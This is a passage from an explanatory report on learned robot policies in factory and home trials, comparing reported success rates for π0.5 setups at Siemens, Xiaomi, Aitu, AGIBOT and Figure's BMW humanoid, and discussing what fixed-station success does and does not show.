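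In a separate comparison on the same equipment, Kim and colleagues trained π0.5 on the full images with the same small amount of data. The model could reach a motor but often grasped it in the wrong orientation, and changing the instruction did not make it choose a different hole. Each method had 150 trials per task, and only the method with restricted images succeeded in more than 99 percent of trials on every task.

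Zhu and colleagues' packing robot at Siemens used a fine-tuned π0.5 for the whole task. The robot had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and fit it into a box beside the product. The team used fixtures to hold the box and bin in place and extra lamps to control the lighting, but they could not fix the positions of the bags in the pile or of the loose parts inside each bag. After 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours' worth, success still "did not meet expectations". Zhu and colleagues give no overall rate for the final tests. In 65 percent of the failures in the two unrestricted trials, some of the bag's contents remained on top of the product, which would stop the box from closing.

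Many failures occurred because the cameras had a poor view, which neither a fixture nor more demonstrations of the same kind would correct. The team also had to give up the workers' technique of shaking the bag to settle its contents, because the policy had no memory and could not reliably reproduce a repeated motion. Instead, the robot lifted the bag and let gravity settle the parts. Shaking the bag is the kind of small manual skill that Perreault had advised factories to look for before installing a robot.

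Companies have published higher success rates for humanoid robots, again at fixed stations and from their own measurements:

- Xiaomi's robot loaded nuts in a car factory for three hours with a success rate of 90.2 percent and a 76-second cycle, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial*. Four months of further work raised the rate to 98 percent, as TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports, while two newer tasks reached 90 percent.
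- Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing equipment, gives a rate of 97 percent for separating pieces of fabric, but only for one type of fabric and one category of product. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) notes that such robots enter factories one station and one repetitive task at a time.
- AGIBOT (2026) reports 64,828 tasks in six days at a tablet factory's quality-inspection section, with a success rate of 99.99 percent.

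Small differences between these percentages matter in production. At 98 percent and 76 seconds per cycle, a robot fails about once an hour. AGIBOT's rate implies six or seven failures in six days. The company earlier gave a success rate of over 99 percent for the same factory, which would allow up to a hundred times as many failures. The figures also depend on what each company counts as a task and whether it counts needing help as a failure.

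The longest of these deployments has no published success rate. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, by the robot maker Figure, describes a humanoid that loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours. The targets were to place all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift, but Figure doesn't give the rates it achieved or specify how much of the robot's control was learned. BMW's account, Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, gives no rates either. The humanoid had to put each part into a welding fixture to within 5 millimeters, and conventional robots then welded the parts. The fixture still supplied the consistent position that the welding robots needed.

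High success at a fixed station is good evidence that a policy can do that job but weak evidence that it has learned the right cue, because a wrong cue can work just as well there. Reported success rates in unfamiliar surroundings are much lower. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without the company's data on human behavior. Household tasks also differ from factory tasks in other ways, so the gap between factory and home results doesn't isolate the benefit of a fixed workstation.
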